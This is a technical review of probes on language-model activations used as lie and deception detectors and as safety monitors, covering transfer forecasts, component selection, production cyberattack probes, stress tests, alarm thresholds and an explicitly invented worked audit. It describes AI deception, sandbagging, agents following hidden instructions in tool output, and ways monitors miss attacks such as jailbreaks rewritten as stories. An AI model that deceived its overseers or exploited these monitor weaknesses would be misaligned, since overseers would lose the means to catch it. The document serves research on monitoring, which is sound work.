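For a large Fisher distance, $M$ thus depends only on $s$. So does AUROC, which is $\Phi(s/\sqrt2)$ when the scores in each class are Gaussian. As $s$ grows, both rise steeply and then level off at nearly the same rate, so most of the curvature cancels when AUROC is plotted against $M$. The table compares this curve with its tangent at the centre, $0.5 + 0.564\,M$, whose slope is $1/\sqrt{\pi}$.

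| Signal-to-noise ratio on the target | Similarity $M$ | AUROC | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.02 |

The slope of the true curve rises slightly, to 0.629 at a similarity of 0.58, and then falls towards zero. The line is therefore inaccurate at similarities near 1, where it predicts an AUROC above 1. The same relationship holds for negative similarities. For example, the probe trained on inverted expectations has an AUROC of 0.28, which corresponds to a similarity of about −0.38.

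### When the line breaks

The derivation depends on four conditions, and Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte measured what happens when each one fails.

The covariance $\Sigma$ has to include the difference between the classes. If the within-class covariance $\Sigma_w$ is used instead, the similarity becomes $s/z$, which, unlike AUROC, does not level off. This substitution lowered $R^2$ from 0.98 to 0.83 on the real activations from the main experiment.

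The reference probe also has to be close to the best linear probe. Logistic regression is close enough, but a difference-of-means probe often is not, because it ignores how the activations vary within each class. Using a difference-of-means probe as the reference lowered the $R^2$ to 0.79 on the same data.

When the Fisher distance is small, a high $M$ does not guarantee good performance, because $M$ measures agreement with the best probe and even that probe may be poor. If the best probe has a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, a similarity of 1 means an AUROC of only 0.76. In simulations that mixed Fisher distances of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2, each task had its own line and the overall $R^2$ was 0.666. A similar problem could arise in practice. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered true and false statements with typos, unusual word order or translation into French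 and Spanish, and trained new probes on the altered text. The less natural the text was to the model, the worse the new probes did. On such a target, an old probe might agree fully with the best probe and still perform poorly.

Finally, the classes must be about equally common. In simulations where the rarer class made up between 0.4% and 50% of the examples, the $R^2$ was 0.84. This condition matters most for a monitor, since deployed models presumably lie in only a small share of their responses. If 1% of the target examples are lies, a probe with a signal-to-noise ratio of 2 still has an AUROC of 0.92, but its similarity falls from 0.71 to 0.20, so the line for balanced classes would predict an AUROC of 0.61. An auditor can avoid this error by computing $\Sigma$ on a balanced sample, which again requires labels.

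### A direct test in another form

An auditor who can train the reference can also test the old probe directly. When the reference separates the classes almost perfectly, its scores can stand in for the labels, so computing $M$ amounts to testing the old probe. The limit $s/\sqrt{4+s^2}$ is exactly the correlation between the old probe's scores and the labels, coded as 1 and −1.

This appears to have happened in the experiments of Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, who split each target dataset in half, computed $M$ on one half and measured AUROC on the other. Their Fisher distances on the first half averaged 285 in the main experiment and were never below 22, whereas an AUROC of 0.95 on fresh data requires a signal-to-noise ratio of only 2.3. The distances were probably so large because each half had fewer examples than the activations had coordinates, which lets a linear probe separate almost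 any labels. If so, the $R^2$ of 0.98 mostly shows that the old probe's performance on one half of a dataset predicts its performance on the other half.

Al Zami and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from an independent test. For probes trained on one dataset and tested on the others, $M$ predicted AUROC with an $R^2$ of 0.82, against 0.19 for the ordinary cosine. The plain correlation between the probe's scores and the target labels did better than either, at 0.93, and needs no reference probe. In a second, preregistered test, they built deception directions from ten families of role-play questions, and the $R^2$ was 0.67 for $M$ and 0.41 for the ordinary cosine.

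Both tests confirm that $M$ compares directions better than the ordinary cosine does. The fit was weaker than in the original experiments, so an auditor should not assume the AUROC will fall within a few hundredths of the line.

The measure could still save effort when a company can't share its users' conversations. The company could publish the covariance matrix and the reference weights, and an outside developer could then estimate how well a probe would do on those conversations without seeing them. The company would have to label the data, but only once, however many probes are tested.

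### A reference without labels

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte suggest avoiding labels by finding the reference with an unsupervised method, such as contrast-consistent search (CCS). CCS takes pairs of a statement and its negation, and looks for a probe that gives the two probabilities adding up to 1 and is confident about which is more likely. Once the reference exists, the formula for $M$ needs only unlabelled activations, so the whole forecast would need no labels. Searches of arXiv in December 2026 found no paper that had tried this.

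Transfer may be hard to predict for CCS probes because CCS does not identify which side of its boundary is true. Swapping "true" and "false" satisfies both of its requirements equally well, so a similarity of 0.71 could correspond to an AUROC of 0.92 or 0.08. A few labelled examples would usually show which side is true.

An imperfect reference is a worse problem. Suppose the reference's score is the sum of two parts of equal variance: the truth of the statement, coded as 1 or −1, and an irrelevant Gaussian cue, such as how formal the wording is. This reference has an AUROC of 0.92. An old probe that detects only truth and one that detects only formality both have a similarity of 0.71 with it. The line therefore predicts an AUROC of 0.90 for both, but the truth probe's actual AUROC is 1 and the formality probe's is 0.5. Without labels, nothing in the data distinguishes the two cases.

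If an auditor could be sure that the unsupervised direction detects truth on the target data, they would also have little reason to keep the old probe, because they could use that direction as the detector instead.

Al Zami and colleagues did use label-free directions as detectors, though not as references for $M$. They had models play deceptive and honest characters and subtracted the average activation of the honest characters from that of the deceptive ones. At each model's middle layer, their main direction averaged an AUROC of 0.90 on the benchmark's lies for Llama and for Gemma, and 0.76 for Mistral. For Qwen the average was 0.44, and on one dataset it was 0.19. As a reference for that dataset, the Qwen direction would tend to give good probes negative similarities and bad ones positive similarities. An auditor without labels would have no warning that Qwen was the exception. (Some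 of the successes may also reflect the wording of the replies more than their honesty.)

Another way to forecast accuracy without target labels or a reference is to measure how often pairs of models disagree on source inputs and on target inputs. If the two disagreement rates follow a straight line, and the error rates follow the same line, the auditor can estimate the error on the target. *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (2023) analyses when this works for networks with fixed random features and a trained linear output, which are mathematically close to probes on a frozen network. The relation holds, at least approximately, for pairs of networks with different random features, but fails for pairs that share their features and differ only in their training examples. Probes trained on different samples of activations from one network resemble the second kind of pair,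 so the method looks unpromising for them.

### Choosing components that transfer

An alternative to predicting whether a probe will transfer is to try to build one that transfers better. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) asked which principal components of the source data such a probe should use.

Their source data were role-play scenarios in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an opportunity to lie. Removing ambiguous responses left 172 deceptive and 59 honest ones. They tested the probe on three other datasets. In two, the model acts as a trader who has used inside information. One tests whether it reports this honestly, and in the other it is asked to confirm a lie it has already told. In the third, the model deliberately does badly on certain tasks (sandbagging). A probe trained on the full role-play activations had an AUROC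 of 0.706 on the trading reports, 0.874 on the trading confirmations and 0.606 on sandbagging.

The activations contained the information needed. Yoo and Skapars trained new probes on each target, using only the first 100 principal components of the role-play data, and got AUROCs of 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869. The old probe had weighted the wrong directions within that space.

Yoo and Skapars then searched for better sets of components. Starting with none, they tried adding each of the 100 components in turn, trained a probe on the role-play data each time, and kept the component that most improved AUROC on labelled target examples. They repeated this until no addition raised AUROC by more than 0.001. The target labels affected only which components the probe could use, and the probe always learned its weights from the role-play data. They tested the resulting probe on target examples that the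 search had not used.

The search chose between 8 and 15 components on average. On the trading confirmations, where the old probe already did well, using the same number of highest-variance components worked about equally well. The table gives the results for the other two datasets.

| Probe | Trading reports | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-play, all coordinates | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role-play, components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
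| Trained on role-play, components chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the target itself | 0.936 | 0.869 |

Removing components can help this much because a source-trained probe may rely heavily on a direction that is useless elsewhere. Suppose two uncorrelated components both have a standard deviation of 1 within each class. In the source data the class means differ by 3 along the first component and by 1 along the second, so the probe's weights are proportional to $(3, 1)$. In the target data they differ by 0 and 2. The probe's signal-to-noise ratio on the target is

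$$\frac{3\times 0 + 1\times 2}{\sqrt{3^2+1^2}} = 0.63,$$

which gives an AUROC of 0.67. Without the first component the ratio is 2 and the AUROC is 0.92, although the probe has learned nothing new. On the source, dropping that component would look like a serious mistake, since AUROC there would fall from 0.99 to 0.76.

### Components and their place in the spectrum

Yoo and Skapars tried three simple rules for finding the same components, and none worked reliably. Choosing the components with the largest variance did much worse than the search on the trading reports and on sandbagging. Choosing those with the largest weights in the role-play probe did no better than using all coordinates. Even choosing those that best separated the classes in the target data did worse than chance on sandbagging when the weights came from role-play. To help a probe transfer, a component has to separate the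 classes in the same direction in both datasets, and a large separation in one does not guarantee that.

A component's variance is of little help in predicting whether it will transfer. With components ranked by variance from 1 (highest) to 100, those that the search chose for the three targets have an average rank of 52, close to the 50.5 expected from random selection. The 15 components with the largest weights in the role-play probe have an average rank of 12 or 13. The probe therefore relied mainly on high-variance directions, as regularised probes tend to do, and most of those directions did not transfer.

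The three lists also share few components. No component appears in all three, and the lists for the two insider-trading datasets share none. Pairs of lists have five overlaps in total, while random lists of the same lengths would have about four. The phrase "the transferable subspace" is therefore misleading if it suggests that one set of components is best everywhere.

This is a problem for any diagnostic based only on the source's spectrum. The role-play data have the same eigenvalues whatever the probe will be used for, so a rule that selects components by eigenvalue would select the same ones for trading reports as for sandbagging.

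The paper's final method selects components by their meaning. A language model (GPT-5-mini) read the eight role-play examples with the highest values on each component and the eight with the lowest. It described the contrast between them and rated from 1 to 10 how useful the component would be for detecting deception elsewhere. No component scored above 6, and Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 that scored 6 in two separate runs. One of these contrasted denying or deflecting a question with giving details. One of the components that the role-play probe relied on most scored only 3, because it seemed to depend on surface cues such as an explicit "No".

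The 19 components closed 78% of the gap between the old probe and the search on the trading reports, and 25% on sandbagging. A probe on the other 81 components did worse on all three targets. The method used no target data, so this counts as a real forecast. The same 19 components also helped on both difficult datasets. However, the sandbagging result is uncertain because each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.02, so chance could account for a good part of the increase from 0.606 to 0.662. The study also used only one model and one source dataset.

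Al Zami and colleagues trained probes in larger models on three principal components of the average activations of role-played characters. On Llama-3.3-70B, transfer averaged 0.639 with a published set of characters and 0.866 after they added ten characters who admit or deny knowing things. Both sets of probes used the three components with the largest variance, so the difference came from the choice of characters. Probes on Llama's full activations averaged 0.732. Probes based on the enlarged set transferred better than full-activation probes on only two of the four models, Llama and Gemma.

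Yoo and Skapars did not test whether their components are repeatable. With 231 responses, the estimated variance of a component has a standard error of roughly 9%, which is probably more than the difference in variance between neighbouring components in the middle of the list. A new sample of role-play could therefore mix the 62nd component with those around it and change what the language model reads in its examples. An auditor could check this by bootstrapping the whole selection and comparing the resulting probes' scores on the same unlabelled target examples.

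## Using the diagnostics in an interpretability audit

These diagnostics are worth running only if their results could change a decision. An auditor usually has to decide whether to accept a claim that rests on a probe, such as "this model has a deception direction", and whether to use the probe to monitor a deployed model. Accepting a claim about how the network works requires structural support or evidence from an intervention, while using the probe as a monitor requires evidence that it transfers and has a workable threshold.

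*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) sorts the evidence for a monitor into three levels. At the first, the probe ranks held-out examples well. At the second, it also outperforms a good classifier that sees only the text. At the third, it also has a threshold, fixed in advance on independent data, that keeps false alarms within a stated limit. Gao audited monitors for four tasks, with best AUROCs between 0.87 and 0.96. Two reached the second level and none reached the third.

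### Probes for cyberattack requests

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (January 2026) describes probes that a team at Google DeepMind developed to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Almost all the training data were short prompts, of which 1,928 were attacks and 1,206 were harmless. The other 41 examples were attacks spread over several turns of conversation.

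Unlike these, the test data included attacks that unfolded over several turns and attacks that used jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards. The team also built very long prompts by surrounding short requests with code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
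|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe with sliding windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% |

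Averaging explains the first row. If the 500 tokens of a harmful request each score 10 points above the other tokens, they raise the average by 5 points in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but by less than 0.01 in one of 900,000. An attention probe learns to weight some tokens more than others, but that evidently wasn't enough.

Using the highest score in the prompt avoids this dilution but gives a long harmless prompt many more chances to cause a false alarm. One probe of this kind flagged 82% of long harmless prompts. The team's preferred design computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It handled long prompts about as well as a probe trained on them, which cost 22 times as much to train. But the preferred design still missed a quarter of the multi-turn attacks and 42% of the attacks that another Gemini model had rewritten as stories.

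For each probe design, the team trained 100 versions from different random starting points and kept the one with the lowest weighted error on validation data. This error counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack, and the team set the threshold to minimise it too. Picking the best starting point instead of a typical one lowered weighted test error by a median of only 0.003, whereas the best design beat the plain linear probe by 0.039. The team preferred the sliding-window design to a close variant with slightly lower test error because the variant's results were more uncertain. That choice used the test data, so the published error of the preferred probe may be slightly too low.

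The team selected probes by error rate at every stage and ran no spectral check. It says its findings informed the deployment of probes in Gemini but does not specify which probe was deployed.

An eigengap or alignment score computed on the short prompts would have missed the long-prompt failure, because those prompts don't show what happens when someone adds code. The calculation above would have predicted the failure without any data. Pasting known attacks into long files, as the team did, tests for it directly and requires no new labeling.

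### Lie detectors and compliance

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, published in September, rebuilt eight earlier probes for truth, lies or deception, one of them in two versions. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer factual questions both as a helpful assistant and as one of 15 characters who reject the facts, such as a flat-earther. Most of the probes separated the true answers from the false ones with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.94.

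In that test, the system prompt alone reveals the label, because only the characters answer falsely. The researchers therefore put the true answers under the character's prompt as well. They also built tests in which truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it. In the compliance test, a user, for example, asks for 7 + 6 with the answer in square brackets. The correct answer comes in round brackets and the wrong one in square brackets, so only the false answer follows the user's formatting instruction.

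| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Both answers under the character's prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Role-play with a motive to lie | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
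| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

All but one of the earlier probes fell below chance on the compliance test. The exception, in the fifth row, still ranked answers backwards on two of the four other tests. Its developers had reversed its direction because that worked better in their own experiments.

As with the negated statements about cities, resampling the training data would probably not have revealed these failures. Cross-tabulating the training labels against compliance, meaning whether each reply did what the user asked, would have been more useful. The probe in the first row learned from conversations in which the user asks for a fact and the model replies truthfully or falsely. Every false reply is also noncompliant. Because the data include no true replies that disobey the user and no false replies that obey, they cannot show whether the probe should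 detect falsehood or disobedience. This check takes minutes and doesn't need activations, but someone has to think of compliance first.

von Klinski and colleagues filled the gap with questions that the system prompt tells the model to answer wrongly. They included both answers and labelled each by whether it was true. The resulting probe passed the compliance test perfectly, as one would expect from its training data. Its 0.98 under the characters' prompts is better evidence, because it had not trained on characters.

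Compliance probably doesn't fully explain the earlier failures. The probe with the worst compliance score did best of the earlier probes when both answers came under the character's prompt, and across all nine versions the rank correlation between the compliance score and the score under that prompt is −0.18. On another model, Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all the researchers' tests for confounders almost perfectly but scored 0.17 under the characters' prompts, so something other than those confounders must have caused the low score.

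### The choice of training prompt

Many deception probes learn from statements of fact that follow an instruction to be honest or dishonest. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (February 2026) compared 2,000 probes trained on Gemma-2-9B with different instructions, facts, layers and ways of selecting tokens. The wording of the instruction explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, the layer 2.7%, the facts 2.5% and the token selection 0.6%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction explained 71.0%.

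Such percentages depend on the options a study tries. This study compared only layers 20, 25 and 31, and including very early layers would presumably have raised the share due to layer choice. Still, the instruction had a large effect in absolute terms. On one set of lies told under pressure, AUROC was 0.37 with the standard instruction and 0.70 with an instruction about dishonesty under pressure.

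An auditor could find this problem early by training the probe with several reasonable instructions and correlating the scores on unlabelled target examples. In the study, six of the deception instructions gave scores with an average correlation of 0.85, while in another group of six the average was 0.53. The choice of wording hardly matters if the correlation is high, but if it is low, the auditor needs labelled target examples to choose among the probes. Even labelled examples don't reliably identify the best probe. When the study repeatedly split each evaluation dataset in half, the best of 16 probes on one half was also the best on the other 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance.

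### What published studies use as a gate

Four searches of arXiv in December 2026 found no published audit that used an eigengap, an alignment score or a direction-stability check to decide whether to accept a probe. The searches did not cover the safety reports that companies publish with their models.

Some work uses similar diagnostics, but not to decide whether to deploy a probe. *Claim-Specific Admissibility of PCA Biplot Interpretations* (2026) checks eigengaps before keeping, rewording or rejecting a claim about a plot of principal components. *The Matching Principle* uses an eigengap to predict when a training penalty will fail. *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP* (2026) measures how similar a detector's direction is across five refits, but doesn't make this a condition for using the detector. Reblitz-Richardson uses a cosine threshold of 0.8 as a direction-stability rule for probes,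 but in a study of moral concepts.

When researchers screen probes before using them, they mostly check accuracy. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) kept a layer's probe if its AUROC on the training data was at least 0.95. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, set stricter conditions before running their study. Their probes predicted whether a model would give inconsistent answers to a question. To pass, a probe needed an AUROC of at least 0.65 and had to beat both shuffled labels and a text classifier. A probe on the embedding of the prompt's last token, which contains no information about the question, also had to have an AUROC close to 0.5.

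In a follow-up analysis, one probe passed these conditions with a score based on only 16 examples. Its AUROC on 12 test examples was 0.33, and Ghosh and colleagues advise treating it as noise. A minimum sample size or a bootstrap would have caught it, so a repeatability check could be added to the usual conditions.

### A worked audit

Suppose a company runs a coding agent that writes a million reports a month about its own work. The company has trained a logistic probe to detect deceptive reports, using 1,000 role-play replies, and its AUROC on 400 held-out replies is 0.98. It wants to use the probe as a monitor. It also wants to publish the claim that the agent has a deception direction within its 64 largest principal components. (The results below are invented.)

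The auditor asks for the role-play replies with their labels and scenarios, 30,000 real reports without labels, and 400 reports from staged tasks, half of them deceptive. The staged reports take the most work, because someone has to design situations in which the agent has a reason to lie and then check what it wrote.

The auditor reads 100 replies labelled deceptive in the probe's training data and finds that 30 are true. That share is realistic, since *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* reports that 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" examples may have contained no deception. The model had answered correctly despite instructions to lie, and the probes scored these examples the same as real lies. The auditor also finds no honest replies that break an instruction and no lies that obey one. The company has to correct the labels, add both missing kinds of example and retrain the probe. Until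 then, the auditor allows it to claim at most that the probe detects instructions to deceive.

**Activations without labels.** At $k = 64$, the bootstrap estimate of the error in the covariance matrix is twice the eigengap, so the auditor rejects the statement about 64 components for now. This isn't evidence against the monitor, which uses all the coordinates. Reducing the ratio of error to eigengap to one half would take about 16 times as many activations.

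**Retraining on the source data.** The new probe again has an AUROC of 0.98 on held-out replies, and a text classifier has 0.93. When the auditor leaves out one role-play scenario at a time, the probe's AUROC drops to 0.91, which is the more realistic forecast for new situations. The directions of two probes trained on separate halves of the data have a cosine of 0.4, but their scores correlate at 0.9. By the Spearman–Brown formula, two probes trained on full samples would have a cosine of about 0.57. The probe's scores are repeatable enough for it to remain a candidate monitor, but its direction is too uncertain for the company to publish as *the* deception direction.

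On the role-play data, the chosen threshold flagged 1% of honest replies, but it flags 20% of the real reports, which are unlabeled. If about one report in 10,000 is deceptive, nearly all the flagged reports are false alarms, so the auditor can measure the false-alarm rate, about 20%, without labels. The scores have apparently shifted upwards by about 1.5 standard deviations. The auditor replaces the old threshold with one that flags the highest-scoring 1% of real reports.

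**Staged reports.** The probe's AUROC is 0.995 on the staged reports, and nearly as high on those in which being honest means disobeying an instruction. Since the labels already give the AUROC, a Mahalanobis similarity is unnecessary. At the new threshold, the probe detects 180 of the 200 deceptive reports (90%, with a 95% interval of 85% to 93%). That is high enough for a trial on real reports, though real lies may differ from staged ones.

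In the intervention test, removing the probe's direction from the activations changes 3% of the agent's reports, and removing a random direction changes 2%. The auditor accepts the claim that these lies are linearly decodable from this layer, but rejects the stronger claim that the agent uses the direction when it lies, because the company has not shown this.

### The threshold and the base rate

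The probe now has 90% detection and 1% false alarms, but most of its alarms will still be wrong. If a share $\pi$ of reports is deceptive, and the probe flags a share $T$ of the deceptive ones and a share $F$ of the honest ones, the share of alarms that are true is

$$\frac{\pi T}{\pi T + (1 - \pi) F}.$$

If one report in 10,000 is deceptive, a million reports include 100 deceptive ones. The probe catches 90 of them but also flags 9,999 honest reports, so 0.9% of its alarms are true. Reviewing the alarms at ten minutes each would keep about ten people busy full time for a month.

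A stricter threshold helps but misses more lies. The table assumes that the scores in each class are Gaussian with equal variance.

| Honest reports flagged | Deceptive reports caught, out of 100 | False alarms per million reports | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 70 | 1,000 | 6.5% |
| 0.01% | 46 | 100 | 31% |

No spectral score could have revealed this problem, because the eigengap, effective rank and alignment do not depend on where the company sets the threshold or how rare deception is in use. AUROC doesn't either, so a high value can be misleading. In one of Gao's tests, a monitor had to predict whether an AI agent would carry out a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output. The monitor had an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instruction.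 For other monitors on the same task, thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms produced 19% to 20%.

Setting a strict threshold also takes a lot of data. To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below $F$, even a threshold at the highest score in the sample requires

$$m \ge \frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1 - F)}$$

independent honest examples. That is 59 examples for a rate of 5%, 299 for 1% and 29,956 for 0.01%. The auditor's 30,000 real reports are therefore barely enough for the strictest row of the table. About three of them are probably deceptive, which makes the threshold safer but lowers detection.

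False alarms also accumulate over a task. If the agent writes ten reports and the probe's errors are independent, a 1% false-alarm rate per report means that 9.6% of honest tasks trigger at least one alarm. If the company plans to interrupt tasks, it should set its false-alarm budget per task.

On these figures, the auditor would accept the probe as a first filter but would not let it block the agent's work automatically. If a second checker has the same 90% and 1% rates and its errors are independent of the probe's, 81 true and 100 false alarms remain per million reports, so 45% of the remaining alarms are true. Assuming independence is optimistic, because both may misclassify the same odd reports. The Google DeepMind team used a similar combination, sending the roughly 8% of prompts with middling probe scores to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer errors than either classifier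 alone, though the error bars were wide.

### Changes to the model

Approval should cover only the version of the agent that the auditor tested. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained safety probes on two language models and reran the frozen probes after updates to the models. Quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision, reduced AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 2% of cases. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, did so in 43% of cases. Across all updates, probes for private information were the most fragile, with a drop of at least 0.05 in 57% of cases, and probes for refusals were the least fragile, with a drop that large in 8%.

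Duan also predicted which probes would degrade, using only information available before the retest. The predictions beat simple averages from past cases in three of four tests, so they are useful for deciding which monitors to retest first. Realigning the new activations with the old ones, without using labels, fixed all 111 failures that Duan tried to repair.

Replacing the model altogether is riskier. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) describes each activation by its angles to a shared set of examples, so that a probe trained on one model can run on another. On multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, probes identified the right answer with an average AUROC of 0.89 on the model they were trained on and 0.73 on other models. The company should therefore keep its 400 staged tasks,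 have each new model write its own reports on them, and have someone label those reports.
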